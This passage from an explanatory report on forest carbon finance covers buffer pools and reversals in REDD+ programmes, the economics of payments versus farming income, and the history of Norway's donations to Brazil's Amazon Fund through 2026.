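| Weak support among the people affected | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Weak institutions or poor coordination | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Failure to address the causes of clearing | 5 | 3 | 0 |
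| Fire, storms and other natural damage | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 26 | 10 |

A programme with medium scores for public support and institutions, and low scores for the other two risks, deposits 20 per cent. Suppose the country above has these scores and its measurements are precise enough to avoid the uncertainty deduction. By the end of year 3 it has earned 10 million tonnes, so it deposits 2 million and sells 8 million.

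After the reversal in year 5, only 7 million tonnes of reductions remain to back the 8 million credits sold. The fund first cancels the country's own deposit of 2 million credits. It would next cancel credits held against measurement uncertainty and credits not yet committed to a buyer, but this country has neither. It therefore takes the last million from the deposits of other programmes, in proportion to their size. The buyers' credits remain valid, but without the other programmes' deposits, no reductions would have backed a million of them.

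The country must then replace all 3 million. After a small, early reversal, a programme puts all its new reductions into the buffer until it has replaced half the required amount, and can then sell up to 30 per cent of its new reductions while it replaces the rest. If the reversal comes in or after the third year, or exceeds half the programme's deposits, the programme cannot sell anything until it has replaced the full amount. Both conditions apply here, so if the country goes back to saving 3 million tonnes a year, it will earn nothing for a full year.

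This gives a government that expects to keep selling credits a strong reason to prevent reversals. But a government that has lost interest in the forest would have to pay for a year of protection before it earned anything again. If a debt remains when the contract ends, the fund cancels any uncommitted credits the country still holds, but there are none to cancel if the country has sold them all.

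The guidelines also cap reversals at the number of tonnes of emission reductions the programme has generated. If emissions in year 5 had reached 25 million tonnes, the overshoot would have been 15 million, but only 10 million would have counted as a reversal. This would still have protected buyers, since no more than 10 million credits ever existed. The other 5 million tonnes would still have entered the atmosphere, and the country would not have had to compensate for them.

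### Are the pools large enough?

If 15 programmes of equal size each deposit 20 per cent of their credits, the pool can cover the loss of all the reductions from three programmes. With deposits of 10 per cent, it can cover one and a half. The pool is safe only if the programmes judge their risks honestly and few of them fail at the same time.

FCPF (2024) told participants at a webinar that some programmes had underestimated their risk and had larger reversals than expected. It warned that the buffer might not hold enough credits. It responded by requiring better evidence for each score, but left the percentages unchanged. To be rated low-risk on one institutional test, for example, a programme's main agencies must now average at least eight years of relevant experience in the past ten. Such experience is weak evidence of what the next government will do. Brazil had been running its action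 plan against deforestation for 15 years when clearing jumped in 2019.

Deposits under TREES, the standard that Guyana uses, are usually smaller. The draft of version 3.0, which Schneider and colleagues reviewed, set them at 5 to 25 per cent, or up to 30 per cent after a reversal. Costa Rica, Ghana and Guyana had each proposed to deposit 5 per cent, and Vietnam 15 per cent. If those four programmes were the same size, their combined deposits would cover 30 per cent of a complete reversal in one of them. Schneider and colleagues thought the deposits were unlikely to be sufficient, and objected that one of the discounts on deposits was given for a statement of intent that any country could make.

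Another discount takes 10 percentage points off the deposit if a country's forest emissions have varied little from year to year. ICVCM's *M49_ART_TREES_v2.0_HFLD_2026* (2026) makes approval of version 2.0 credits from high-forest, low-deforestation countries conditional on removing this discount. The council also asked for a process to show that each deposit suits the country's risk. Without the discount, a country on the 5 per cent minimum would deposit 15 per cent. The council was right to object, because TREES credits these countries against a reference level that assumes clearing is about to increase, so it cannot consistently reduce their deposits because past emissions were stable.

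The best-known test of a buffer pool comes from California, where companies in the state's emissions trading system can use forest offsets nominally guaranteed for 100 years. *California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized* (Badgley et al., 2022) estimated that wildfires had used up nearly a fifth of the pool in less than ten years. The loss equalled at least 95 per cent of the credits that projects had deposited to cover fire for the full 100 years. Sudden oak death alone could use up all the credits set aside for disease and insects.

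The pool had not run out, because the administrator could draw on credits deposited against other risks. New projects add credits, but they also increase the amount of forest to insure. The result shows how badly a risk score can underestimate a growing threat, though it does not apply directly to tropical programmes, which cover larger areas and face more danger from farming and politics.

Concern about buffer pools persists. Gupton and colleagues, a group that included people from project developers and an insurer, want to keep the pools but doubt that the pools alone can cover increasingly frequent and severe losses. The possible additions they list are insurance, trust funds, and accounting that gives less credit for riskier or shorter storage. Most have had little or no use so far.

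### Credits that expire and payments that stop

Negotiators instead chose expiring credits for tree planting under Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism. A temporary credit expired at the end of the commitment period after the one in which the project received it, and the buyer then had to replace it. If the trees were still standing, the project could receive new credits and sell them. A long-term credit lasted until the end of the project's crediting period, but the buyer had to replace it sooner if the forest lost the carbon.

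Temporary credits put the risk on the buyer, who pays less as a result. If a permanent credit costs *P*, its price grows at a rate *g* a year and the buyer's interest rate is *r*, a credit that lasts *T* years is worth at most

*P* × [1 − ((1 + *g*)/(1 + *r*))^*T*]

If a permanent credit costs $20, the interest rate is 5 per cent and prices stay constant, a temporary credit lasting five years is worth $4.33. If the price of a permanent credit is expected to rise by 5 per cent a year, the temporary credit is worth nothing, because waiting to buy a permanent one saves the buyer no money. The European Union's emissions trading system did not accept temporary credits, which removed much of the potential demand.

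A payer can also pay every year for forest that is still standing, as the Tropical Forest Forever Facility proposes to do per hectare. At 5 per cent interest, paying $1 a year for ever costs the same as paying $20 today. If the forest burns after eight years, the payer has spent $8 and can stop. Annual payments keep giving the country a reason to protect the forest, but only as long as they last and are worth more than clearing it. They do not make the carbon suitable for a permanent offset, because a buyer that has already emitted its own tonne would still need a replacement if the forest were lost.

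### The Amazon Fund's donations

The Amazon Fund has no buffer and no duty to replace lost results. Its agreements with Norway describe the payments as donations, and Brazil does not have to return them if deforestation rises.

If clearing rises above the fund's reference level, Brazil cannot raise any money for that year, but it does not carry the excess forward as a debt. Its own 2006 proposal to the UN would have required it to do so. Donors can stop making new payments, as Norway did in 2019, but they cannot recover money they have already paid.

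The no-refund rule is easier to defend for a donation than for an offset. Norway paid for past years in which Brazil kept clearing below the reference level, and it gained no right to emit more. If later clearing cancels out that reduction, Norway has paid for a delay. The defence is weaker if Norwegian politicians treat the donations as a substitute for cutting emissions at home, because a reversal would then do the same damage as with an offset, although no registry would record the link between the donations and Norway's emissions.

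### After the contract ends

The Carbon Fund requires each programme to arrange equivalent cover at least a year before its contract ends. The new arrangement must include a pooled buffer, a deposit rate at least as high as before, and independently checked monitoring until 31 December 2040. If the programme has done this, the fund transfers its share of the remaining buffer; otherwise, the fund cancels it.

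Suppose the country above had kept its 10 million tonnes, and the fund cancelled the country's full buffer deposit of 2 million when the contract ended. The forest could then lose up to 2 million tonnes, and the remaining reductions would still cover the 8 million credits sold. The buffer would not replace any losses beyond that.

FCPF's *Process Guidelines* (2026) require programmes that sell credits to airlines to transfer to ART, the operator of TREES. ART will then manage the buffer and report reversals until the end of 2040, according to ICAO's *CORSIA Eligible Emissions Unit Programme Change Notification Form* (2026). The World Bank's forest funds are closing, and most programmes prefer to move to TREES, according to an FCPF meeting agenda (2026). Even with the transfer, a tonne saved in 2024 is covered for only 16 years.

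The draft of TREES 3.0 required programmes selling to airlines to take part for 20 years, but set no minimum for others, which could leave at any time. ART would cancel a departing country's remaining buffer credits and treat any later reversal as covered, so a country that had deposited 5 per cent of its credits in the buffer could leave the other 95 per cent without protection. Schneider and colleagues recommended that ART treat all of a departing country's credits as reversed. That would be more honest accounting, but buyers would benefit only if the buffer pool or the country could replace the credits.

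ICVCM's conditions for high-forest countries include 20 years of monitoring and compensation, counted from the start of the first crediting period. A tonne saved in year 1 is therefore covered for almost 20 years, but a tonne saved in year 19 is covered for only about one. Schneider and colleagues suggested a fixed period of 50 or 100 years for all countries, but few governments can bind their successors for that long. If a later government clears the forest after the cover expires, ICVCM's conditions don't require that government or the airline to replace the credits, and the extra carbon stays in the air.

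## Payment levels, the cost of forgone farming and who receives the money

A payment can keep a forest standing only if it exceeds what someone would gain by clearing it, which economists call the opportunity cost. The conservation union IUCN (2010) defines this as the net income per hectare that people give up by not logging a forest or not turning it into farmland. IUCN expected compensation for this loss to be the largest cost of any REDD scheme, "assuming it is paid". The farmers and companies that lose the income often receive no compensation, because the money goes to governments.

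### From dollars per tonne to dollars per hectare

To compare a carbon price with farm income, multiply it by the carbon in the forest:

payment per hectare = tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare × price per tonne

Estimates of the forest's carbon content differ. *Efficient Conservation of the Brazilian Amazon* (Araujo, Costa and Sant'Anna, 2025) estimates that the average forested plot outside protected areas holds the equivalent of 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The Amazon Fund uses 367 tonnes, and Silva, Perrin and Fulginiti (2019) assume 484 tonnes (132 tonnes of carbon).

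| Tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare | At $5 a tonne | At $10 | At $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $1,500 | $3,000 | $15,000 |
| 367 | $1,835 | $3,670 | $18,350 |
| 484 | $2,420 | $4,840 | $24,200 |

The payer gives this sum once for each hectare that would otherwise have been cleared, whereas a ranch earns money every year. The fair comparison is with the ranch's present value, which is what all its future income is worth today. If the land earns *A* dollars a year forever and the interest rate is *r*, the present value is *A*/*r*. A profit of $50 a year is worth $1,000 at 5 per cent interest and $500 at 10 per cent.

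Ranching earns little on most Amazon land. *The Costs and Benefits of Reducing Carbon Emissions from Deforestation* (Nepstad, Soares-Filho and colleagues, 2007) reported that ranchers kept less than one animal per hectare and generally made well under $50 per hectare a year. Mongabay's *Is Amazon conservation worth more than clearing for cattle or soy* (2007) gave a higher range of $80 to $110.

Soy earns much more, but only where soil, climate and roads allow it. Nepstad and colleagues' figures imply that the most valuable 370,000 square kilometres of forest, largely land suited to soy, would yield about $3,600 a hectare over 30 years. Butler, Koh and Ghazoul calculated in 2009 that a hectare of oil palm in Southeast Asia was worth between $3,835 and $9,630 over the same period. The last column below uses the Amazon Fund's figure of 367 tonnes in every row.

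| Use of the cleared land | Present value per hectare | Carbon price that matches it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranching at $50 a year | $1,000 | $2.70 |
| Ranching at $80–110 a year | $1,600–2,200 | $4.40–6.00 |
| Soy | $3,600 | $10 |
| Oil palm | $3,800–9,600 | $10–26 |

At $5 a tonne, the payment is more than the income from a weak ranch, roughly equal to that from a good one, and half that from soy. At $10, it is well above ranching income and about equal to soy income. At $50, it exceeds them all. The forest on the soy land is thinner than average, at about 300 tonnes a hectare, so the price needed to match soy income there is nearer $12. All these farm incomes date from before 2010.

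The estimated cost of forgone farming also depends on what counts as a loss. Silva and colleagues used Brazil's 2006 farm census to estimate that preserving a hectare cost $797 a year in agricultural GDP. That comes to about $16 per tonne of carbon dioxide at 10 per cent interest, and twice as much at 5 per cent. But agricultural GDP includes wages, and a ranch hand who loses one job can usually find another, so $16 overstates the lasting loss. Ranching profit, by contrast, can understate the loss. Mongabay noted that people cleared much of the land to speculate on it or to protect their savings from inflation, and someone who expects to sell the land later may clear it even if the cattle lose money.

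### From the Stern Review to recent models

Early estimates encouraged governments to see forest protection as a cheap way to cut emissions. The Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, calculated in 2006 that protecting forests in eight countries responsible for 70 per cent of land-use emissions would initially cost about $5 billion a year in lost income. Two years later the Eliasch Review put the finance needed to halve the world's forest emissions by 2030 at $17–33 billion a year, assuming that countries could sell the reductions in a global carbon market. Critics thought such early studies underestimated the cost to small farmers.

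Nepstad and colleagues divided the Brazilian Amazon into squares of 4 square kilometres, estimated what soy and cattle could each earn there over 30 years, and used the higher figure. Compensating every square would have cost $257 billion, or $5.50 per tonne of carbon. This equals $1.50 per tonne of carbon dioxide, which is below the Amazon Fund's price. Excluding the 6 per cent of forest with the highest costs reduced the total to $123 billion.

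These totals assume that the payer gives each owner exactly what that owner would lose, but a carbon market pays everyone the same price per tonne. The Rights and Resources Initiative, a coalition that campaigns for community land rights, points out that owners whose land is hardly worth farming would then receive more than their opportunity cost. For example, paying $10 for every tonne of carbon dioxide in the forest that Nepstad and colleagues mapped would cost about $1.7 trillion, nearly seven times their estimate of the lost income.

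In newer models, landholders respond to prices over time. Araujo and colleagues followed 5.7 billion satellite pixels from 2008 to 2017 and estimated how the choice between forest, pasture and crops depended on yields, transport costs and the carbon on each plot. If landholders went on as before, the forest outside protected areas would eventually lose about half its carbon. The researchers simulated a charge on clearing in proportion to the carbon lost. They estimated the damage from each tonne at $50. A charge of $2.50 a tonne achieved 60 per cent of the emissions reduction achieved by a $50 charge, and $5 achieved 81 per cent. At $10, 95 per cent of the carbon stayed in the forest.

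Small charges have such large effects because land is a rancher's main input. At 300 tonnes a hectare, a charge of $5 a tonne adds $1,500 to the cost of a hectare of new pasture, which may be worth no more than that. The same sensitivity makes forests vulnerable to rising cattle prices. In the model, a lasting 10 per cent rise eventually reduced forest cover by about 17 per cent.

The simulation describes a price that landholders themselves face. A foreign payment to the government has the same effect only if officials use it to pay landholders for keeping trees or to make punishment for felling them more likely.

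Assunção, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Carbon prices, forest conservation and reforestation in the Brazilian Amazon*, modelled the government's side of the decision as a single planner weighing cattle against carbon at 1,043 sites. To estimate how much Brazil had valued its forest in practice, they adjusted the carbon price until the amount of land cleared in the model between 1995 and 2008 matched the actual amount. The matching price was $6.80 a tonne, but it fell as low as $2.80 when they assumed the planner was more cautious about uncertain data on farm yields and carbon, so it is only a rough guide.

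They then added a foreign payment for each net tonne of carbon dioxide the region absorbed, including through regrowth. Without the payment, farmland spread from 15 to about 20 per cent of the region in 30 years. At $10 or more a tonne, the planner gave up most ranching. The table shows present values in billions of dollars.

| Foreign payment per tonne | Value of cattle output | Output lost | Payments received |
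|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 376 | – | 0 |
| $10 | 88 | 288 | 128 |
| $15 | 48 | 328 | 228 |
| $20 | 26 | 350 | 325 |
| $25 | 16 | 360 | 417 |

Assunção and colleagues write that $10 a tonne is enough to compensate Brazil for the lost cattle output, but this is true only if one also counts the benefits Brazil gets from its own forest, which they value at $6.80 a tonne. The foreign money alone exceeds the loss only at $25 a tonne. The true break-even price is probably lower, because they count all cattle sales as lost income, although ranchers could put some of their labour and capital to other uses. Norway's climate and forest initiative funded part of Assunção's research.

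### Why the price was $5

Brazil offered a round figure of $5 as the Amazon Fund's price, and Norway accepted it. The price was not based on any of these calculations, and it was the same for soy land and remote forest. Norway then used it for Guyana, where the pressure on forests came from gold mining rather than ranching.

Brazil used the official price of $5 a tonne mainly to calculate how many tonnes each donation covered. *Amazon Fund 10 Years Later* (Correa, van der Hoff and Rajão, 2019) reports that the fund had received about $1.2 billion by the end of 2017. That was about 30 cents for each of the 4.2 billion tonnes Brazil had claimed, so the incentive was much weaker than the official price suggests. Inflation has also reduced the value of $5 by about a third since 2008. Some later buyers have offered more, including the LEAF Coalition of governments and companies, which set a minimum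 of $10 a tonne.

A low price can still be enough for a large reduction in clearing if the government doesn't have to compensate the people who clear. Much of the clearing in the Brazilian Amazon is illegal. Landowners there must keep 80 per cent of their property under forest, and land grabbers occupy public forest in the hope of an amnesty. Assunção and colleagues argue that because the authorities have often tolerated this, the rate of clearing depends more on how much governments value the forest than on how much ranchers do. When the government became less tolerant, it policed the forest, created protected areas and restricted farm credit, and clearing fell by more than 80 per cent between 2004 and 2012. It did not compensate ranchers for their lost income.

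Policing is cheap compared with paying for avoided clearing. In 2014, Brazil's environmental enforcement agency, IBAMA, budgeted $50.6 million for preventing deforestation, fighting fires and carrying out inspections, according to Correa and colleagues. At $1,835 a hectare, the same sum would pay for about 27,600 hectares of avoided clearing, less than 5 per cent of the forest area that Brazil lost in the year to July 2025.

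The budget does not account for political opposition. Ranchers vote and lobby, and a president who depends on their support may want far more than the cost of enforcement. Enforcement also works less well where clearing is legal. A company with a valid licence for an oil palm plantation can demand compensation if the state cancels it, and $5 a tonne will not cover its lost profit. Poor farmers who clear without permission are easier to stop, but they bear a loss that the foreign payment was supposed to cover.

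### Project grants in Brazil

Nepstad and colleagues proposed how to divide the money before the Amazon Fund existed. In the tenth year of their programme, indigenous people, rubber tappers and small farmers would have received $253 million, private landowners $90 million and government agencies $189 million. Each eligible forest family would have received $1,200 a year, half the minimum wage. Landowners would have received a fifth of their opportunity cost for forest that the law already required them to keep, and the full cost for any forest beyond that.

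Brazil chose project grants instead. The national development bank, BNDES, manages the fund and pays organisations that submit acceptable proposals. By the end of 2024, the fund had received $1.5 billion in donations, approved $815 million and paid out $644 million, or 43 per cent of what it received, according to BNDES's *Activity Report 2024*. About half the money went to public bodies and half to non-profit organisations. BNDES counts 259,000 people who benefited from sustainable production projects, but that figure does not measure how much income they gained.

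Part of the delay was political, since the Amazon Fund approved no projects from 2019 to 2022, under Bolsonaro. Approvals have since sped up. Sinimbú (2025), in *Projects approved under Amazon Fund surpass BRL 1 billion in 2025*, reported that the fund approved 1.19 billion reais in the first half of 2025, more than a fifth of the 5.6 billion it had approved in 16 years. By November 2025 it had reached three quarters of the municipalities in the Amazon region, according to BNDES's *Amazon Fund Quadruples Approvals and Expands Reach in Climate Finance Push*.

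The funding covered a wide area but often did not match where people were clearing forest. Correa and colleagues traced the 96 projects approved by 2017 to municipalities, using weights to divide the money when a project covered several. Of the ten municipalities with the most deforestation in 2017, only two were among the 100, out of 775, that received the most per hectare. This comparison makes the targeting look somewhat worse than it was, because municipalities at the frontier can be huge, which lowers their funding per hectare. The grants were also concentrated in 64 municipalities that had lost a lot of forest since 2000, but they tended to arrive after clearing there had slowed or most of the forest had gone.

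The researchers blame the fund's passive approach. BNDES mostly waited for applications, and its calls for particular kinds of project accounted for only 8.4 per cent of the money. Organisations with experienced staff were better at applying, so half of the non-profit recipients received 80 per cent of the money that went to non-profits. Applicants' preferences also shaped how the fund allocated its $667 million in commitments.

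| Purpose | Commitments, million dollars |
|---|---|
| Registering rural properties and their forests | 113 |
| Satellite monitoring of deforestation | 76 |
| Managing protected areas and indigenous lands, and zoning | 66 |
| Inspections and environmental police | 30 |
| Land titles for small and medium-sized farms | 4 |
| Sustainable production | 202 |
| Other purposes | 176 |

Some grants may have replaced money that Brazil would have spent anyway. IBAMA's budget for this work fell from $50.6 million in 2014 to $29.1 million in 2017, and the fund covered part of the gap. The budgets of INPE and of another monitoring agency, CENSIPAM, also shrank as their grants grew. Norway's agreement with Brazil required the money to add to public spending. Correa and colleagues do not claim that the grants caused the cuts, since Brazil was in a deep recession. Without the fund, IBAMA might have carried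 out fewer inspections.

### Village shares and direct contracts

Guyana now gives part of its carbon income directly to villages. When its credit sales to Hess began, the government set the villages' share at 15 per cent, and each village spends its portion according to its own plan. Villages received roughly $69 million between 2023 and 2025, far more than they received from the Norwegian agreement. Most of Norway's money had first gone into a fund run by the World Bank or towards the Amaila Falls dam. According to the Center for Global Development's *Guyana's Forest Preservation Agreement* (2018), one project meant to give land titles to 68 indigenous villages had delivered 15.

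A fixed share is simple to check if the government publishes its sales, but it does not depend on how much forest a village protects or how much income its residents give up. A village surrounded by gold deposits may give up far more income than one that miners have no interest in.

Ecuador and Costa Rica pay landholders under contract. Socio Bosque, which Ecuador started in 2008, offered private owners up to $30 a hectare each year for their first 50 hectares and less for additional land, down to 50 cents for each hectare above 10,000. Its contracts run for 20 years, and indigenous communities can also sign them. Costa Rica, which partly funds its programme with a fuel tax, paid about $64 a hectare a year for forest protection in the early 2010s.

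These contracts pay the person who decides whether to clear most directly. But at 5 per cent interest, $30 a hectare each year for 20 years is worth $374 today, well below the figure for even the weakest ranch in the table above. Owners who could farm profitably have little reason to sign, while those with steep or remote land can collect the money for forest they would have kept anyway. Costa Rica enrolled thousands of hectares at a comparatively high rate, yet an evaluation of its programme found hardly any reduction in clearing, which was already low. A government can reduce the amount spent on forest that is not at risk by offering more for threatened land, but then neighbours with equally dense forest receive different amounts, and those who have left their forest alone may receive the least.

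### Who owns the carbon and who must consent

A government that accepts a plain results-based payment only has to report a national total. To sell a carbon credit, it also needs the right to sell the carbon. Some countries treat forest carbon as public property, while others attach it to the land or the trees. If the law is unclear, a state and a village could both sell the carbon in the same forest. Brazil tried to prevent this in its carbon market law of December 2024, which recognises landowners' rights to credits from their land and lets them withdraw that land from a state government's programme.

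The best-known dispute is in Guyana, where the government sold credits based on the whole country's forest, including forest on indigenous land. In March 2023 the Amerindian Peoples Association, an indigenous rights group, complained to ART, which had issued the credits. It argued that the government had not obtained the villages' free, prior and informed consent, which means agreement given in advance, without pressure and with adequate information. The government replied that it had consulted villages for months and that the National Toshaos Council, which brings together elected village leaders, had endorsed its plan. The association did not accept that the council could consent on behalf of individual villages. ART rejected the complaint.

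The disagreement was partly about what counts as consultation. Guyana's earlier consultations on the Norwegian agreement had involved about 0.5 per cent of the population. The Center for Global Development calls this unprecedented for the country but notes that critics found the process "one-way". Villages without legal title to their traditional land were in an even weaker position because the government could treat that forest as its own.

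National accounting complicates a village's refusal to take part in REDD+. If each village could remove its forest from the calculation, clearing could move there without lowering the national result. A government could solve this by still measuring the forest but leaving the village's share of the credits unsold. It would then earn less, and it would have to agree with the village on the size of that share, which is difficult when credits are based on a national reference level rather than a count of the village's own trees.

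### Rewarding those who cleared most

Suppose one landowner has been clearing 5 hectares a year and a neighbouring village has cleared none. If neither now clears any land and the payer gives $1,835 for each hectare of reduced clearing, the landowner earns $9,175 a year and the village earns nothing. Guyana's blended reference level was meant to correct the same unfairness between countries.

Paying for all standing forest avoids that, but it spreads the money over land that nobody was about to clear. The planned Tropical Forest Forever Facility would pay this way, at about $4 a hectare a year, and would reserve a fifth of the payments for indigenous peoples and local communities.

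Nepstad and colleagues tried to limit rewards for past clearing. Only landowners with legal title would have qualified for compensation, and anyone who bought forest after a cut-off date would have received nothing, because the land's price should already have reflected the restrictions on it. They did not regard payments to forest peoples as charity, since Indigenous lands held back clearing as effectively as parks did and more of them lay on the active frontier. A village that has cleared nothing may have spent years keeping out loggers and ranchers, and it may need money to continue. The researchers' budget included $13 million a year for residents to patrol the boundaries of 1.3 million square kilometres of these reserves, or $10 per square kilometre.

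## Norway's agreements with Brazil and Indonesia

Norway offered Brazil $1 billion in 2008 and Indonesia up to $1 billion in 2010 if they cleared less forest. By the end of 2018, Norway had paid Brazil $1.2 billion. Indonesia had received nothing for its results when it cancelled its agreement in September 2021. Payment under both agreements depended on measured deforestation, but neither agreement broke down over a measurement. Norway stopped paying Brazil after the Brazilian government abolished the committees that oversaw the money. Indonesia cancelled its agreement after arguing with Norway for more than a year about the conditions for a single transfer.

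### Who controlled the Amazon Fund

Brazil and Norway announced their plan at the Bali climate conference in December 2007. Dias (2022) writes in *The Public Institutional Integrity of the Amazon Fund* that the plan surprised Brazilian officials, who had expected rich countries to buy offsets but not to donate. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva created the Amazon Fund by decree in August 2008. Norway made its offer a month later, according to IceNews' *Norway offers Brazil a billion to save the Amazon* (2008).

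Brazilian institutions ran the fund. BNDES, the national development bank, received the donations and chose the projects. A steering committee called COFA, which included civil society groups, set the selection criteria. The environment ministry calculated each year's emission reductions, and a technical committee, CTFA, certified them. BNDES could then raise donations up to the value of the certified reductions. Each donor received a non-tradable certificate.

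Donors took no part in these decisions, which Dias calls uncommon for REDD+. Brazil had insisted that BNDES rather than the World Bank manage the money, because it saw foreign control as a threat to its sovereignty. Norway accepted this but required BNDES to publish annual reports and hire outside auditors, and required the government to keep the structure laid down in the 2008 decree. Brazil never had to repay a donation when clearing rose, but the agreements allowed donors to ask for unused money back.

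At first, Norway transferred money only when BNDES could show an immediate need for it, so slow project approvals delayed donations no matter how much deforestation fell. By December 2012 the bank had approved 36 projects and paid out $55 million. The donors had made only five transfers, totaling $116 million. In 2013 Norway began paying on proof of reduced emissions instead. The fund received $654 million that year, about half of everything it received up to 2018.

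Norway fulfilled its original offer in 2015, seven years after making it (The Nordic Page, *Norway Pays One Billion Dollar to Brazil for Reduced Deforestation*, 2015). By 2018 Norway had given 94 per cent of the fund's $1.29 billion. Germany had given $68 million, and Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company, had given $8 million to reduce its environmental fines.

### Paying for the past or for the future

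Norway and Brazil agreed on how to calculate results but not on how long afterwards they could be paid for. Brazil claimed $21 billion for results since 2006, arguing that those reductions had already benefited the rest of the world. From 2013, Norway paid only for the previous year's results, and only Petrobras consistently paid for those of 2006. An official at KfW, the bank that handles Germany's donations, told researchers that no donor would want to pay for something achieved ten years earlier.

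The donors preferred recent results because they wanted to encourage further reductions, but their own approach also gave Brazil only a weak incentive. As long as the certified result was worth far more than the donors gave, a larger result did not by itself bring in more money. Suppose extra inspections would avoid another 10 million tonnes of emissions next year, worth $50 million at the fund's price. Under Brazil's interpretation, those tonnes would add about a quarter of 1 per cent to a claim that the donors did not intend to pay in full. Under the donors' interpretation, the tonnes would come from an eligible year, but neither Norway nor Germany had promised to pay for every tonne.

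The ceiling on donations mattered only after it had fallen sharply. The value of a year's result dropped from $2.5 billion in 2015 to $41 million in 2017, because clearing had risen and the reference level had fallen. From then on, an extra tonne of avoided emissions could have made a real difference to how much the fund was allowed to raise.

Norway also hoped to buy future reductions through the projects that BNDES financed. *Norway to provide NOK 670 million to Brazil following reduction in deforestation* (Norwegian Office of the Prime Minister, 2024) describes these "dual benefits", in which Norway pays after deforestation has fallen and Brazil spends the money on reducing it further. Norway had much less evidence for the second benefit than for the first. Its 2013 agreement required reports on how the fund was helping to cut emissions, but evaluators found a year later that BNDES had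 not published any and that neither side seemed very concerned.

The concern grew as deforestation stopped falling. In March 2015 Norwegian and German officials asked BNDES for a clearer strategy, and in 2018 Norway's Auditor General called for better evaluation of the projects. Brazil considered it enough for a project to support national forest policy. It is hard to estimate how many tonnes of emissions a land registry or a better-equipped environment agency prevents, but without such an estimate Norway could not show that the spending was producing the further reductions it wanted.

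Linking payments to past results was also meant to keep Norwegian voters' support. Per Fredrik Pharo, climate and environment director at Norway's aid agency, defended the link as the way to make the fund politically viable and justify its cost at home, according to the Organisation of Ibero-American States, OEI (2024). Ministers can cite satellite measurements to show that Brazil has done what Norway is paying for.

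### The suspension of 2019

In April 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro signed a decree abolishing all federal committees that had not been created by law, including COFA and CTFA. The environment ministry could have asked him to restore the two committees but chose not to, and the abolition took effect at the end of June.

Norway and Germany suspended their donations in August. Brazil had removed both the committee that certified its results and the one that decided how to use the money. Without these committees, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Climate and Environment's *Norway's contribution to the Amazon Fund for 2019* (2019), Norway had "no legal and technical basis" for that year's payment. Norway could therefore stop paying without first showing that deforestation was out of control.

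The formula would soon have stopped the payments anyway, because clearing in the year to July 2019 exceeded the fund's reference level and left no result to certify for that year. The governance condition allowed Norway to react before Brazil had published the annual figure.

In September Norway also barred BNDES from using Norwegian money for new projects, but the bank continued to pay for projects it had already approved. Two further decrees, in November 2019 and February 2020, removed the committees from the fund's founding decree and took away the bank's power to raise donations. Bolsonaro could make these changes without a vote in Congress because Lula had created the fund by decree.

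Dias reports that the idle balance reached an estimated 3.58 billion reais, more than the environment ministry's planned 2022 budget of 3.01 billion. The fund is separate from the federal budget, so a shortage of public money could not explain the freeze. Nine of the proposals left without funding in 2019 would have helped state governments prevent and control clearing.

The suspension put little pressure on Bolsonaro, who mocked it. Brazil could spend the donations only on forest protection and related work, so Bolsonaro, who saw conservation as an obstacle to development, lost little when they stopped. State environment agencies and charities, which had not caused the breach, lost much more.

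Political parties and civil society groups challenged the government in the Supreme Court over the unspent money. In April 2022 the court annulled the abolition of COFA as unconstitutional. However, the government remained unwilling to run the fund, so the committee had still not resumed work that November. A bill to put the fund into law was still waiting for a Senate vote in mid-2022.

### The restart and the latest payments

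Lula won the presidential election in October 2022, and within a week Norway and Germany said they wanted to resume cooperation. On 1 January 2023, his first day in office, he restored the steering committee and the plans against deforestation. The next day the Norwegian Ministry of Climate and Environment confirmed in *The Amazon Fund is re-activated* (2023) that BNDES could use the existing money for new projects. It also called Bolsonaro's abolition of the committee and the plans a breach of the original agreement.

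The Amazon Fund could restart so quickly because the donors had left their money in it. New money from Norway took longer. Norway promised another $50 million in December 2023 and signed the agreement in June 2024 (Rodrigues 2024, *Norway allocates additional $50 mi to Amazon Fund*). In November 2024 it announced 670 million kroner, about $60 million, after deforestation had fallen 31 per cent in a year.

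Thelma Krug, a former vice-chair of the UN's climate science panel, argued in July 2024 that Norway had increased deforestation by freezing the fund, which demobilised enforcement agents and institutions. As a result, she said, Brazil could no longer get below its reference level and qualify for payment. She asked Norway not to impose a "moratorium". Pharo denied that there was one and pointed to the new donation, which OEI puts at 273 million reais.

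Clearing had already jumped before the donors acted, which counts against part of Krug's argument. The freeze may still have prolonged the rise by delaying enforcement projects. If she was right about the reference level, Norway had either credited an older result or paid without any result, departing from its practice of rewarding only results from the preceding year.

According to Revista Amazônia's *Noruega anuncia R$ 350 milhões para o Fundo Amazônia* (2026), Norway announced its latest donation, of 600 million kroner, on 9 November 2026, after a much larger fall in clearing in the Amazon. The area cleared had fallen by 41.8 per cent to 3,335 square kilometres, the lowest figure since measurements began in 1988. Norway will transfer the money after a final check of the results, which it expects to finish by the end of the year.

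The Norwegian Ministry of Climate and Environment's *Norway provides NOK 600 Million to Brazil for historic low deforestation* (2026) says that Brazil has reduced deforestation by 70 per cent in four years. That fall is measured from the very high level of clearing at the end of Bolsonaro's term, so it partly reflects how bad deforestation had become. Compared with the previous low of about 4,600 square kilometres in 2012, deforestation has fallen by 27 per cent, which is still a considerable achievement.

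Norway's payments have not kept pace with the decline in deforestation. By November 2026, Norway had given the fund about 9.4 billion kroner, only 1.1 billion more than it had given by 2018. Including the new donation, its payments since the restart have averaged about 425 million kroner a year, roughly half the average for 2009 to 2018. The fund needed less cash because much of the earlier money was still unspent.

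The United Kingdom, the European Union, the United States, Switzerland, Denmark, Ireland and Japan have joined Norway, Germany and Petrobras as donors to the Amazon Fund, according to Revista Amazônia. Some of their donations are small. Switzerland, for example, promised 5 million francs, just over $6 million (Nascimento, *Switzerland to donate USD 6 million to Amazon Fund*, 2025). Norway's new donation will bring the total to 5.64 billion reais (Jornal de Brasília, *Noruega doa R$ 350 milhões ao Fundo Amazônia na COP 31*, 2026).

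Before that payment, Norway's share of the total was 72 per cent, measured in reais. That measure overstates how much the fund has diversified since 2018, because the real has lost value and recent donations therefore count for more. Even so, the fund no longer depends almost entirely on Norway, and a future Brazilian government that broke the rules would have to answer to more donors.

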